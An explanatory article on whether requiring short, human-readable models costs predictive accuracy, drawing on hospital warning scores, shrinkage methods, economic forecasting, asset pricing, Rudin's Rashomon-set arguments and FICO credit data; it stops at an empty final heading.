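# Does requiring short, human-readable explanations reduce predictive accuracy?

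## What a short, readable explanation is and how its cost is measured

Statistical models help people decide which hospital patients need urgent attention, which loans to grant and which shares to buy. Some consist of a few terms that a person can check in a minute. Others combine hundreds to millions of quantities, and nobody can follow how a particular prediction is calculated. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether requiring the short kind means accepting worse predictions.

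Hospitals use early warning scores to rank patients by how likely they are to deteriorate. Staff can calculate the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) by hand, turning a few vital signs into points and adding them up. A newer score, eCARTv5, uses a long series of small decision trees to combine 97 quantities from the patient's electronic record, including laboratory results, age, time of day and nurses' assessments. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) compared how well the two scores predicted transfer to intensive care or death within 24 hours, using 205,946 admissions to 21 American hospitals. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking, MEWS reached 0.709 and eCARTv5 reached 0.828.

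Some of that gap must have causes other than keeping MEWS short enough to calculate by hand, since eCARTv5 uses blood tests and MEWS does not. We need a few terms to separate the effect of a score's length from other causes.

### Sparse models, dense models and shrinkage

A predictor, or feature, is an input to a model or a quantity the modeller computes from the inputs, such as a patient's highest breathing rate in the past day. A sparse model uses only a few of the available predictors or terms, while a dense model uses most or all of them. A readable model consists of terms that an informed person can understand and check. Out-of-sample performance is how well a model predicts cases it was not fitted to. Only this kind of performance matters here, because a model with enough adjustable weights can reproduce its training data perfectly, including patterns that arose by chance.

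The oldest way to fit a linear model, least squares, picks the weights that make the squared errors on the training data as small as possible. With many predictors those weights swing widely from one sample to the next. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, put the remedy as a trade: accept a little systematic error (bias) to get rid of a lot of this instability (variance). Shrinkage makes the trade by pulling the weights towards zero. Two versions of it recur throughout the literature. If yᵢ is the outcome for case i, xᵢⱼ the value of predictor j for that case, and βⱼ the weight on that predictor, they choose the weights that minimise

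Ridge regression: Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

Lasso: Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers usually choose it by cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts, and for each candidate λ they fit the model on four parts and test it on the fifth, repeating until each part has been the test set once. They keep the λ with the lowest average error.

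Ridge yields dense models and the lasso sparse ones, although the two penalties look alike. Suppose least squares gives three uncorrelated, suitably scaled predictors the weights 3, 1 and 0.2. With λ = 1, ridge halves each weight, to 1.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The lasso subtracts 0.5 from each and stops at zero, which leaves 2.5, 0.5 and 0. The squared penalty on a tiny weight is almost nothing, so ridge gains little by removing it, whereas the lasso's penalty falls at the same rate until the weight reaches zero. In Tibshirani's example, the lasso kept three of eight measurements on men awaiting prostate surgery.

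An overparameterized model has more adjustable weights than training observations. It can fit its training data exactly, including the noise, and was traditionally expected to fail on new cases as a result. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed that it often does not. As they added terms to a model of handwritten digits, the error on new digits fell, then rose to a peak where the number of terms equalled the 10,000 training images and the model was useless. Past the peak the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern double descent. At the peak, there is almost no choice of weights that fit the data, and terms with little bearing on the outcome get huge weights to fit the noise. Past it, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the method picks the set with the smallest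 sum of squared weights. (For linear regression this is "ridgeless" regression, the limit of ridge as λ goes to zero.) Extra terms let that sum shrink. If one predictor needs a weight of 6 to fit a case, three copies of it can each have a weight of 2, and the sum of squares drops from 36 to 12. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, showed that in linear models the variance keeps falling as terms are added. The peak matters less than its fame suggests, because it is not expected under suitable shrinkage and generally does not appear when developers scale up language models, as Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*.

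Models do predict well beyond the peak, though, and the explanation is fairly simple. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the number of weights is a poor measure of a model's complexity, and that a flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions works well. In Wilson's example, a fifteenth-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power did as well as or better than both a plain quadratic and an unpenalized fifteenth-order polynomial, on small and large samples. But this kind of simplicity doesn't make a model easier to read. The smallest-norm solution spreads its weight over every available column, which steadies its predictions but also means it can't be written out briefly.

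### AUC, R² and the Sharpe ratio

The hospital figures above are values of the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. For example, if two patients who deteriorated scored 9 and 4, and three who remained stable scored 6, 3 and 1, there are six pairs to compare. The patient with 9 scored higher than all three stable patients, and the patient with 4 scored higher than two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

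Because the AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases, it can make a model of a rare event look better than it is. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) measured an AUC of 0.895 for eCARTv5 across 362,926 hospital stays. But at their moderate-risk threshold, only about 17% of the readings that would have raised an alert were followed within a day by death or a transfer to intensive care.

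For outcomes that are quantities, such as height or next month's return on a share, the usual measure of accuracy is R², which is one minus the ratio of the model's total squared error to that of a simple baseline, normally the average. If the true values are 1, 2 and 3, guessing the average of 2 every time gives a total squared error of 2. Predictions of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 give a total of 0.5, so R² is 0.75. R² can be negative on data that wasn't used to fit the model. Predictions of 3, 2 and 1 give a total of 8 and an R² of −3, which means they are less accurate than guessing the average.

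Investors care more about what a strategy earns for the risk it takes than about forecast errors. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A strategy that beats the safe rate by an average of 6% a year, with a standard deviation of 12%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. One that beats it by only 4%, with a standard deviation of 5%, has a ratio of 0.8 and is better by this measure.

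### Three demands that go by one name

Someone who asks for an explainable model may want a model with few terms. They may instead want terms that an informed reader can understand, however many there are. Or they may accept any kind of model as long as each decision comes with a short explanation. Discussions of the accuracy tradeoff often switch between these requirements, although the effect on accuracy may differ for each.

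The case for few terms rests on the limits of attention. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, plus or minus two. She adds that sparsity is useful in some fields and not in others, and that no single definition of an interpretable model will ever be sufficient. Whether people can understand each term is a separate question from how many terms there are. Any nurse knows what eCARTv5's most important input means, since it is the highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours, but nobody could hold all 97 inputs in mind together. Conversely, a model with three terms is sparse but unreadable if each term is a mixture of thousands of genes.

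Requiring only a short explanation beside each decision constrains the model least, because the model itself can be as complex as needed. Rudin describes the common arrangement, in which a second, simpler model imitates the first and supplies the reasons. This after-the-fact explanation does not reduce accuracy, but it may be false. If the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%. Even perfect agreement would not show that the reasons are correct. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. An imitation could match its outputs closely while giving race as the reason. Requiring an explanation to be both short and faithful, meaning that it reports what actually determined the decision, constrains the model itself and may therefore reduce accuracy.

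### The cost of readability and how to misjudge it

The cost of readability is the loss in out-of-sample performance when the best readable model replaces the best dense model built from the same data:

cost = performance of the best dense model − performance of the best readable model

The definition compares the best possible readable model with the best possible dense one, but researchers only have the best models they managed to find. The accuracy gap in a published table is therefore an estimate, which is too large if they put too little effort into the readable model and too small if they put too little into the dense one.

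The most common mistake in comparing readable and complex models is to neglect one side. Edelson and colleagues ran six warning scores on the same hospital stays. The AUC of eCARTv5 was 0.138 higher than that of MEWS (0.757) and 0.066 higher than that of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS, 0.829). Staff can work out both MEWS and NEWS without a computer, so choosing NEWS as the readable score cuts the apparent loss of accuracy by about half. Even that comparison doesn't use the best short score that could be built for those hospitals, because MEWS and NEWS are published point systems, whereas the developers of eCARTv5 fitted their model to 901,491 admissions. (AgileMD, the company that markets eCART, is among the affiliations listed on both the comparison and the eCARTv5 development study.) Greater complexity also didn't guarantee greater accuracy, since NEWS beat the Epic Deterioration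 Index, a proprietary AI score with an AUC of 0.808.

Giving the models different inputs also distorts the comparison, because the gap then includes the value of the extra information. A fair comparison with eCARTv5 would let the readable model choose its few items from all 97. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, an October 2026 study of deaths in intensive care, controls for this by comparing its neural network not only with standard severity scores but also with a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) that uses exactly the same inputs. Any difference between the network and the regression comes from the form of the model. The regression is still dense, though, because it uses everything in the record.

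A difference in accuracy between a short model and a longer one can also be due to chance. *Co-occurring leukocytosis and hyperglycemia identify patients at high risk of subsequent mortality*, a 2026 study of brain haemorrhage, added information on white blood cells and blood sugar to a simple coma score, and the AUC in an outside group of patients rose from 0.803 to 0.811. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.024 to 0.041, which is compatible with either a useful gain or a small loss. The result therefore doesn't show that the longer model is better, or that the two are equal.

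Test data can also resemble the training data too closely. *Acute seizure risk in patients with encephalitis* (2022) introduced a points score for seizures in people with brain inflammation. In cross-validation within the original patients, it had a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 72%, which for a yes-or-no test amounts to an AUC of 0.69. When *International evaluation of the SEIZUre Risk in Encephalitis (SEIZURE) score* (2025) tested the basic score on patients from around the world, the AUC was 0.58, so a readable score can also do worse on new patients. A dense model has more ways to fit patterns specific to one hospital, so a test inside that hospital may well favour it, but this needs checking case by case. The comparison of MEWS with eCARTv5 largely avoids this problem, because Churpek and colleagues developed their model in Illinois and tested it in four other states, on samples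 so large that chance is not a concern. Its weaknesses are that the two models had unequal inputs and that MEWS was not tuned.

### Breiman's Occam dilemma

The modern debate goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who helped develop both decision trees and random forests. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) wrote that in prediction "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". He called this the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler is better. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. A random forest builds perhaps a hundred trees, each partly at random, and combines their predictions by vote. Breiman graded the single tree A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and the forest A+ for prediction and F for interpretability.

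In Breiman's table of errors on ten data sets, the forest had a lower error than the tree on every one. It misclassified 6.2% of new cases against the tree's 17.1% on handwritten digits, and 2.9% against 5.9% on breast cancer. On diabetes the difference was small, 24.2% against 25.3%. Both methods used the same inputs, unlike those in the hospital comparison. However, the trees were weak competitors because they came from a 1984 procedure that picks one split at a time and never optimises the tree as a whole. Rudin (2025), who denies that the conflict is general, emphasises this weakness in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. On the digits, Breiman also reports two dense methods that were more accurate than the forest, a neural network with an error of 5.1% and another method with 4.1%. The digit tree is also hardly readable, because it splits on the brightness of single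 pixels.

Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works. In practice, that means using a dense model and explaining it afterward.

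## The view that accurate prediction needs many small influences

Breiman found that complicated methods usually predicted better than a single tree. Some economists think this is true in their field because growth, crime and share prices depend on many things, most of which matter only a little. Leaving out one of these small influences barely reduces accuracy, but leaving them all out can remove most of it. If 100 uncorrelated predictors each explained 0.3% of the variation in an outcome, a model that used all of them with the right weights would have an R² of 0.30, while one that used only five would have an R² of 0.015.

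In practice, forecasters have to estimate the weights from limited data, which is the traditional argument for short models. The statisticians Box and Jenkins advised using "the smallest possible number of parameters for adequate representations", which Kelly (2025) calls "Textbook Rule #1" in *The Virtue of Complexity*. Economists who reject the rule reply that shrinkage can control the estimation errors, so forecasters don't need to drop predictors.

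### A model that allows both selection and shrinkage

Neither the lasso nor ridge can settle whether a sparse or a dense model suits the data better, because each favours one kind from the start. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, built a linear model that can be either. Their method is Bayesian. They start with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible weights, and combine it with the data to get a posterior, the distribution that remains plausible afterwards. Their prior for the weight βᵢ on each predictor is

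βᵢ = 0, with probability 1 − q

βᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²γ²), with probability q

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior, because it combines a spike at zero with a spread of other values.

The first main parameter, q, is the probability that a predictor is in the model. If q is 0.05, about five of 100 candidates will have a nonzero weight. If q is 1, all of them will, and the model is a ridge regression. The second, γ², controls how far the included weights can be from zero, so a small γ² means strong shrinkage. Giannone and colleagues estimated both from the data. They began by treating all values of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and did the same for the share of the variation that the predictors explain.

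Together these two assumptions prevent large models from having an unfair advantage. With 100 standardised predictors and a q of 0.1, the predictors are expected to explain half the variation when γ is about 0.32. With a q of 1, the same share requires a γ of 0.1. A dense model therefore spreads the same explanatory power over more predictors, each with a smaller expected effect. Giannone and colleagues point out that the comparison is fair only if shrinkage is an option, since otherwise leaving predictors out would be the only defence against overfitting and sparsity would emerge almost by construction.

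They tested the method on artificial data with 200 observations and 100 candidate predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 mattered. It recovered roughly the right share of relevant predictors when the predictors explained 25% or 50% of the variation, but tended to find too few when they explained 5%. The lasso, with a standard theoretical penalty, vastly overstated sparsity when all 100 mattered, because it set many small but useful weights to zero. The new method may instead find a dense model when the true one is sparse. This can happen if a few real predictors are closely correlated with a large set of irrelevant ones, because a mixture of the irrelevant ones can substitute for the real ones.

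### One sparse dataset out of six

Giannone and colleagues applied the model to six datasets that economists had already used for prediction.

| Outcome | Candidate predictors | Observations | Most plausible share of predictors (q) |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 months | About 0.23 |
| Economic growth by country, 1960–1985 | 60 | 90 countries | Near 1 |
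| Yearly return on US shares above the safe rate | 16 | 68 years | 1, but with very little evidence |
| Monthly returns on individual US shares | 144 | About 1.4 million | Intermediate |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 state-years | Very close to 0 |
| US court rulings on government seizure of property | 138 | 312 circuit-years | Near 1 |

Only the murder data are clearly sparse. One predictor, the square of income per head, was in the model 65% of the time, another was in it about 10% of the time, and the rest appeared much more rarely. (The model always included a measure of the abortion rate and an indicator for each year, so even here the full equation has more than one term.)

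A value of 0.23 for industrial production corresponds to using about 30 of the 130 indicators, but the posterior doesn't identify a particular 30. Many different sets of about that size fit almost equally well, and no indicator is consistently left out. One likely reason is that the indicators overlap. If two measures of employment carry much the same information, a model needs one of them, but either works about as well. A short list chosen from such data would make the choice of indicators look much more certain than it is.

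The more important test of whether readability reduces accuracy is how well the models forecast new cases. For industrial production, Giannone and colleagues fitted their models to data from the 1960s, forecast 1970, then added a year to the training data and repeated this 45 times. They used similar splits for the other datasets. Their main forecast averaged over all the models, giving more weight to those with a higher posterior probability. They compared it with averages restricted to models with at most five or ten predictors, scoring each by how much probability it had assigned to the actual outcome. The restricted averages generally did worse, except on murder rates. Picking a single small model usually did worse still, and the lasso and other selection methods beat the full average in only a few cases, by small margins.

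These results support the view that short models lose accuracy in economics, but the size of the loss varies a lot. For individual share returns, all the methods had nearly identical squared errors. For the yearly market return, model size made little difference because there were few observations and little of the return was predictable. Using every predictor was not always best. For the court rulings, the ridge regression with all 138 predictors gave less accurate point forecasts than the average over models.

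In every dataset, Giannone and colleagues could look back over the test results and find a single model that beat their average. The average's squared error was 25% higher than that model's for industrial production and 45% higher for the court rulings. They warn that choosing a model this way is a form of overfitting, since nobody could have identified it beforehand. Still, the loss they measured comes partly from the difficulty of finding a good single model rather than from the lack of one.

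### The objection that the prior creates the result

Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, argue that the method biases the results towards dense models. Giving a predictor a tiny weight or no weight leads to almost the same forecasts, so the data can't show whether its weight is tiny or zero. The normal distribution in the prior makes tiny weights common. The model may therefore include many predictors that don't improve its forecasts.

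Fava and Lopes tested this on five of the six datasets, leaving out the individual share returns. First they added two columns of random numbers to each dataset and checked how often the model included them. In the murder data it rarely did, as it should, with rates of 1.6% and 3.9%. The rates were between 12% and 21% for industrial production and the court rulings. But they were about 55% for country growth, and 71% and 48% for the yearly market return, where one random column ranked third of 18 predictors. Fava and Lopes drew only one pair of random columns per dataset, so the figures could change with another draw.

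They then replaced the normal distribution with a Student t distribution, which makes large weights more likely and so separates included from excluded predictors more sharply. With the heaviest-tailed version, only seven of the 130 industrial indicators were in the model more than half the time. For the court rulings, the number fell from 106 to 30, out of 138.

The last experiment used 68 simulated observations of 16 predictors, only three of which mattered. Both priors identified the three when there was little noise, but with so few observations, neither was reliable when the three explained only a bit over a quarter of the variation. The normal prior then included two irrelevant predictors more than half the time. The heaviest-tailed prior avoided that mistake but missed one of the real predictors more than half the time.

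The objection seriously weakens the estimates of how many predictors matter, especially for country growth and the yearly market return. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022), a study of models that forecast several economic series together, likewise found that the measured sparsity depended strongly on the prior. Giannone and colleagues had noticed part of this themselves. They reported in *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (2018), a summary for the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, that clearer patterns of sparsity appeared in all six datasets once they forced q to be very small.

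However, the experiments do not test whether the sparser models forecast better, and Fava and Lopes agree that economists shouldn't assume sparsity without evidence. The forecasting results are therefore the better argument for dense models. *The Fragility of Sparsity* (Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard, 2025) adds some evidence that does not rely on a spike-and-slab prior. It compared estimates that assume sparsity with ordinary least squares in three economic applications, and its tests tended to reject the assumption in all three. But it studied how well regression coefficients are estimated, and a model can get those wrong and still forecast well.

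### Pricing shares with 360,000 factors

The largest model in those six datasets had 284 candidate predictors. But Didisheim, Ke and colleagues (2025) claim in *APT or “AIPT”?* that models of share returns keep improving as the number of terms rises into the hundreds of thousands.

Their model estimates a pricing kernel, also called a stochastic discount factor, which is a set of weights that converts uncertain future payoffs into prices today. Investors value an extra pound more in a recession than in a boom, so payoffs in a recession get a higher weight. Suppose the two are equally likely, with weights of 1.2 for the recession and 0.8 for the boom. A share that pays £80 in the recession and £120 in the boom is worth half of 1.2 × 80 plus half of 0.8 × 120, or £96. An asset with the payoffs reversed is worth £104. Both pay £100 on average, but the share earns its owner a return for taking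 risk, while the other asset works like insurance.

Nobody can observe these weights directly, but economists can estimate them from returns. One form of the kernel equals one minus the return on the portfolio with the highest possible Sharpe ratio. This is because if some asset offered a better reward than the kernel implied, adding it to the portfolio would raise the ratio further. A high Sharpe ratio on new data is therefore a sign that the estimated kernel is close to the true one.

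Researchers usually build this portfolio from a few factors. A factor is the return on a portfolio whose holdings depend on some company characteristic, such as size or recent share performance. Since the 1970s, most research has followed arbitrage pricing theory (APT), which assumes that a small number of common factors drive returns. Didisheim and colleagues call their alternative "artificial intelligence pricing theory", or AIPT.

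The researchers rank American companies each month on 130 characteristics. To make new characteristics, they multiply each company's 130 rankings by random numbers, add up the results, rescale the total, and take its sine and cosine. Each set of random numbers gives two new characteristics for every company, so 180,000 sets give 360,000. Each new characteristic defines a portfolio, whose return is a factor. The procedure adds no information about the companies, but it allows the model to approximate almost any curved or interacting relationship between the original characteristics and the best portfolio.

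A version of ridge regression then sets the weights on the factors using the latest 360 months of returns. At full size, the model has 1,000 weights for every month of training data, far beyond the point where double descent begins. The test measures the portfolio's return in the following month, then moves forward one month and repeats the process, covering 1993 to 2023.

The largest model had an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of 3.7, compared with 0.8 for a well-known six-factor model (Fama and French's five factors plus momentum) and 1.2 for a rival five-factor model. Didisheim and colleagues also measured how badly each model mispriced 153 portfolios from earlier research. The largest model's error was 54.8% lower than the six-factor model's and 50.4% lower than the five-factor model's.

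The large model has far more inputs in those comparisons, the same problem as in the comparison of hospital scores. To address this, Didisheim and colleagues built 360,000 factors from only the five characteristics behind the six-factor model. The Sharpe ratio rose from 0.74 to between 1.93 and 2.50, depending on the amount of shrinkage. This is much better evidence that the form of the model matters. But the six-factor model is a published standard that nobody tuned to be the best short model of these data. A short model with a few well-chosen curves or interactions might close some of the gap.

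Very small companies, whose shares are hard to trade in quantity, also account for much of the 3.7 ratio. When Didisheim and colleagues used only the largest fifth of companies, by New York Stock Exchange size bands, the ratio fell to 1.6. That is still about twice the six-factor model's ratio on all shares, but it's a more realistic guide to what an investor might gain. They did not deduct trading costs when calculating the ratio.

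Didisheim and colleagues tested whether most of the 360,000 factors were redundant by compressing them into principal components. The first component is the combination of factors that captures the most of their joint variation, and each later component captures the most of what remains. With five components the Sharpe ratio was 1.3, and with 25 it was 2.9. Adding more components, up to 360, usually helped and never hurt. Components that account for little of the variation in returns evidently contain useful information about average returns.

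Even the five-component model is unreadable, because every component is a mixture of all 360,000 factors, so this failure doesn't show whether a readable model could do as well. A different approach is to keep a few of the factors and drop the rest. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) argues that this kind of sparsity is compatible with a very large starting list.

Dickerson, Julliard and Mueller (2026), in *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo*, reached a similar conclusion about density by averaging over 18 quadrillion possible combinations of factors that other researchers had proposed for shares and corporate bonds. The resulting kernel needed dozens of factors, and a portfolio based on it had an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of 1.5 to 1.8 between 2004 and 2022. A prior that favoured sparse models lowered performance, but the result still beat existing models.

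Dickerson and colleagues' explanation is less favourable to the idea of many separate influences. When they removed the factors most likely to belong in the kernel, performance dropped only slightly. They conclude that many of the factors are noisy measures of the same underlying risks. If so, a long list helps for the same reason that averaging the readings of several thermometers does, and a short model might do well if someone could measure the underlying risks directly.

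### When more factors help

Adding factors does not always help, even in the theory Didisheim and colleagues developed to explain their results. Extra factors bring the model closer to the true kernel, but they also leave less data for estimating each weight. If a model already had exactly the right form, more weights per month of data could only lower its expected Sharpe ratio. Large models can perform better in practice because small ones leave out so much.

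Which effect is stronger depends on how the variation in factor returns is divided among independent sources, as measured by the eigenvalues of the factors' covariance matrix. Large models have an advantage when no small group of sources dominates. The authors compare two cases. In the first, the tenth source has a hundredth of the variance of the first, which is equivalent to having about 2.5 equally important sources. Performance peaks with a small model when there is little shrinkage, and with moderate shrinkage extra factors neither help nor harm. In the second case, the tenth source has nearly a third of the variance of the first, and the authors put the equivalent number at roughly 500. The Sharpe ratio then keeps rising as the model grows, given suitable shrinkage.

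The real results look like the second case. The overall scale of that calculation was set to match the observed Sharpe ratio, so agreement on the level is no evidence for the theory. The shape of the curve is better evidence, and so is a separate check that found the covariances of 3,600 of the factors were also closer to the second case. But the two cases are only illustrations, and the data could fit something in between.

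Two of the four authors have links to AQR Capital Management, an investment firm. Kelly works there as well as at Yale, and Malamud is a consultant to it. The paper discloses both links and notes that AQR may or may not use similar techniques. Kelly and Malamud had earlier reported, with Kangying Zhou, that very large models can also help investors time the market as a whole. An investment firm could benefit from a finding that elaborate models beat simple ones, so a replication by researchers with no such connection would be useful. Dickerson and colleagues, who list only academic affiliations, support the broader claim that the kernel is dense but did not test the 360,000-factor model.

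## The view that simple models lose nothing

The economists' case for dense models is based on outcomes with many weak influences. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has mostly studied different problems, such as predicting who will default on a loan or commit another crime, using tables with a few dozen columns. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. In the 2025 paper on Breiman's dilemma, Rudin went further, writing that very sparse models perform about as well as complicated ones on most tabular datasets with partly random outcomes.

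Her view grew out of work on New York City's power grid, which she began in 2007. Her team tried to predict fires and explosions in manholes from repair tickets and cable records, some of them dating from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the engineers could understand the regression model, and their comments helped the team find and fix problems in the data, which made the predictions more accurate. Benchmarks don't measure this benefit because their data is fixed.

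### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film with four conflicting accounts of a murder. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, made it measurable. Let F be a class of models, L̂(f) the average loss of model f on the training data, f̂ the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ a small margin. Then

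Rashomon set: R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

Rashomon ratio: number of models in R(F, θ) ÷ number of models in F

Suppose F contains 10,000 decision trees, the best of them is wrong on 20% of cases, and θ, the extra error allowed, is one percentage point. The Rashomon set is every tree that is wrong on at most 21% of cases. If 50 trees qualify, the Rashomon ratio, which is the set's share of F, is 0.5%. For infinite classes, the ratio uses volumes instead of counts.

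### From many good models to a simple one

The argument involves a complex class of models and a simpler class inside it, such as all linear models and linear models with only a few whole-number weights. If m simple models were scattered at random through the complex class, and the Rashomon ratio were r, the chance that none of them is in the Rashomon set would be about (1 − r)^m. With 100,000 simple models and a ratio of 0.0053%, about five simple models should be in the set, and the chance of none is 0.5%. With 1,000 simple models, the ratio would have to be 0.53% for the chance of none to be the same.

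Analysts also need to be able to pick a good simple model using limited data. Suppose at least one simple model has an expected loss on new cases within γ of L*, the expected loss of the best complex model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove that the simple model with the lowest training loss, f̂₁, then satisfies

L̂(f̂₁) ≤ L* + γ + b√(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − ε, where b is the largest possible loss and n the number of observations. With 10,000 observations, a γ of one percentage point and 99% confidence, the simple model's training error is at most about 2.5 points above the best complex model's error on new cases. Because the simple class is small, training error is also a fair guide to how its models will do on new cases.

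In practice, simple models are not a random sample of complex ones, as the three authors acknowledge. Another of their theorems therefore assumes that every good complex model has a simple neighbour, meaning a simple model whose predictions differ from its own by at most a distance δ. It also assumes that similar predictions have similar losses. If several models in the Rashomon set are all more than 2δ apart from each other, each must have a different simple neighbour. The more such models the set contains, the more simple models there must be that are nearly as accurate.

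The argument depends largely on the assumption that every good model has a simple neighbour. If that is true, the best model has one too, so an accurate simple model exists however small the Rashomon set is. A large set only adds more of them. Whether simple neighbours exist depends on the data.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr tested the idea on 38 classification datasets, most of which had 15 to 25 predictors. They ran five methods on each, including logistic regression and random forests. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees seven levels deep, and counted a tree as good if its error was within five percentage points of the best. Wherever the ratio was relatively large, the five methods had training accuracies within about five points of each other, and these accuracies did not drop much on new data. The methods also performed alike on some datasets with small ratios, so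 similar performance doesn't prove that the ratio is large. Still, researchers can run several methods as an easy check, and if the methods perform alike, a search for a simple model is probably worthwhile.

But five points is a generous margin. By that standard, Breiman's tree and forest were equally good at classifying breast cancers, although the tree made twice as many errors. The "large" ratios were also only around 10⁻³⁷ percent. With ratios that small, the random-scatter argument gives its 99% assurance only if there are more than 10³⁹ simple models. (*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* warned in its 2019 version that the ratio can look too small when a class is overparameterized.) The experiment therefore supports a correlation between large ratios and good simple models, but the random-scatter argument doesn't explain it.

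### How noise could lead to simpler models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why good simple models might be common when outcomes are partly random. Two borrowers with identical records can fare differently because one loses a job. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases, and chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes. The model's error rate rises to 26%, and the variance of its error on a single case, p(1 − p) for an error rate of p, rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

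Higher variance makes training error a less reliable guide to error on new cases. Analysts who cross-validate see flexible models do worse on the held-out data, and they respond with a stronger penalty, a shallower tree or a simpler type of model. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four datasets, cross-validation selected shallower trees as the noise increased.

A simpler class of models usually has a higher Rashomon ratio, meaning that a larger share of its models are good. Adding a level to a decision tree greatly increases the number of possible trees, and most of the new ones are bad. On 14 datasets, the ratio fell as tree depth rose from one level to seven. By the 2022 argument, once analysts have moved to a simpler class, some of its good models may be simpler still.

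The ratio can't be used to compare accuracy across classes, because it compares each model with the best in its own class. A class of single-split trees can have a high ratio even if every tree in it is inaccurate. In this account, simple models stay competitive because the analyst chooses the class by cross-validation, which favours a simpler class only when it predicts better.

But the model that predicts better need not be short. Ridge regression also deals with noise, and it keeps every predictor. The theorem in which Semenova and colleagues link noise directly to a higher Rashomon ratio is about ridge regression, and some theorists argue that weak signals favour dense models. How strongly noise favours simpler models also depends on the amount of data. In the 2023 paper's bound, the main term in the gap between training error and error on new cases shrinks with the square root of the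 number of observations, so a large enough sample can support a complex model even when outcomes are noisy. Semenova and colleagues say that their experiments support the link between noise and the Rashomon ratio better than their theorems do.

### An example from credit scoring

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released data for a competition to explain black-box models, which are too complicated or secret for people to follow. The organisers thought that no readable model could be as accurate as a black box. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares several methods of predicting default on this data, using 23 features of a person's credit history.

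Some of their readable models are generalised additive models. These replace each weight in a linear model with a curve:

prediction = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A reader can check each curve separately. In a model of reoffending, for example, the curve for age can show risk falling and then leveling off, which a straight line can't show.

| Model | Form | Accuracy on new cases | AUC |
|---|---|---:|---:|
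| Random forest | Many trees combined | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | Many trees, each correcting the earlier ones | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Neural network | Eight layers | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Support vector machine | Curved boundary between the two groups | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Logistic regression | Weighted sum | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model | Several small models combined by another small model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
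| Sparse additive model | 11 features | 72.4% | 0.791 |
| Optimised decision tree | 7 leaves (final groups) | About 72% | – |

A readable model scored highest, so on this data readability either made no difference to accuracy or slightly improved it. The two shortest models were about 1.5 to 2 points less accurate than the best one, but most of the accuracies varied by around two points between test sets, so the gap could be due to chance.

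Rudin and colleagues argue that if readable models do well on data chosen for a competition about black boxes, they should do well on many other problems. That seems too optimistic. The borrowers in the data appear to be an unusually risky group, and every method was wrong about more than a quarter of them. According to the noise argument, simple models should do best under these conditions.

However, there is older evidence from the same company. Bruce Hoadley, who designed scoring models there, replied to Breiman in 2001 that models with 27 to 36 characteristics had all performed equally well. His scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm.

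Models with equal accuracy can rely on different information. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled an external estimate of risk, the loss of the boosted trees rose by 18%, but that of the logistic regression rose by only 2%. Scrambling a measure of how much revolving credit people were using raised the regression's loss by 23% and left the two-layer model's unchanged. An explanation can therefore accurately describe how a readable model reached its decision, even though an equally accurate model would have a different explanation.

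### Why short models are hard to find

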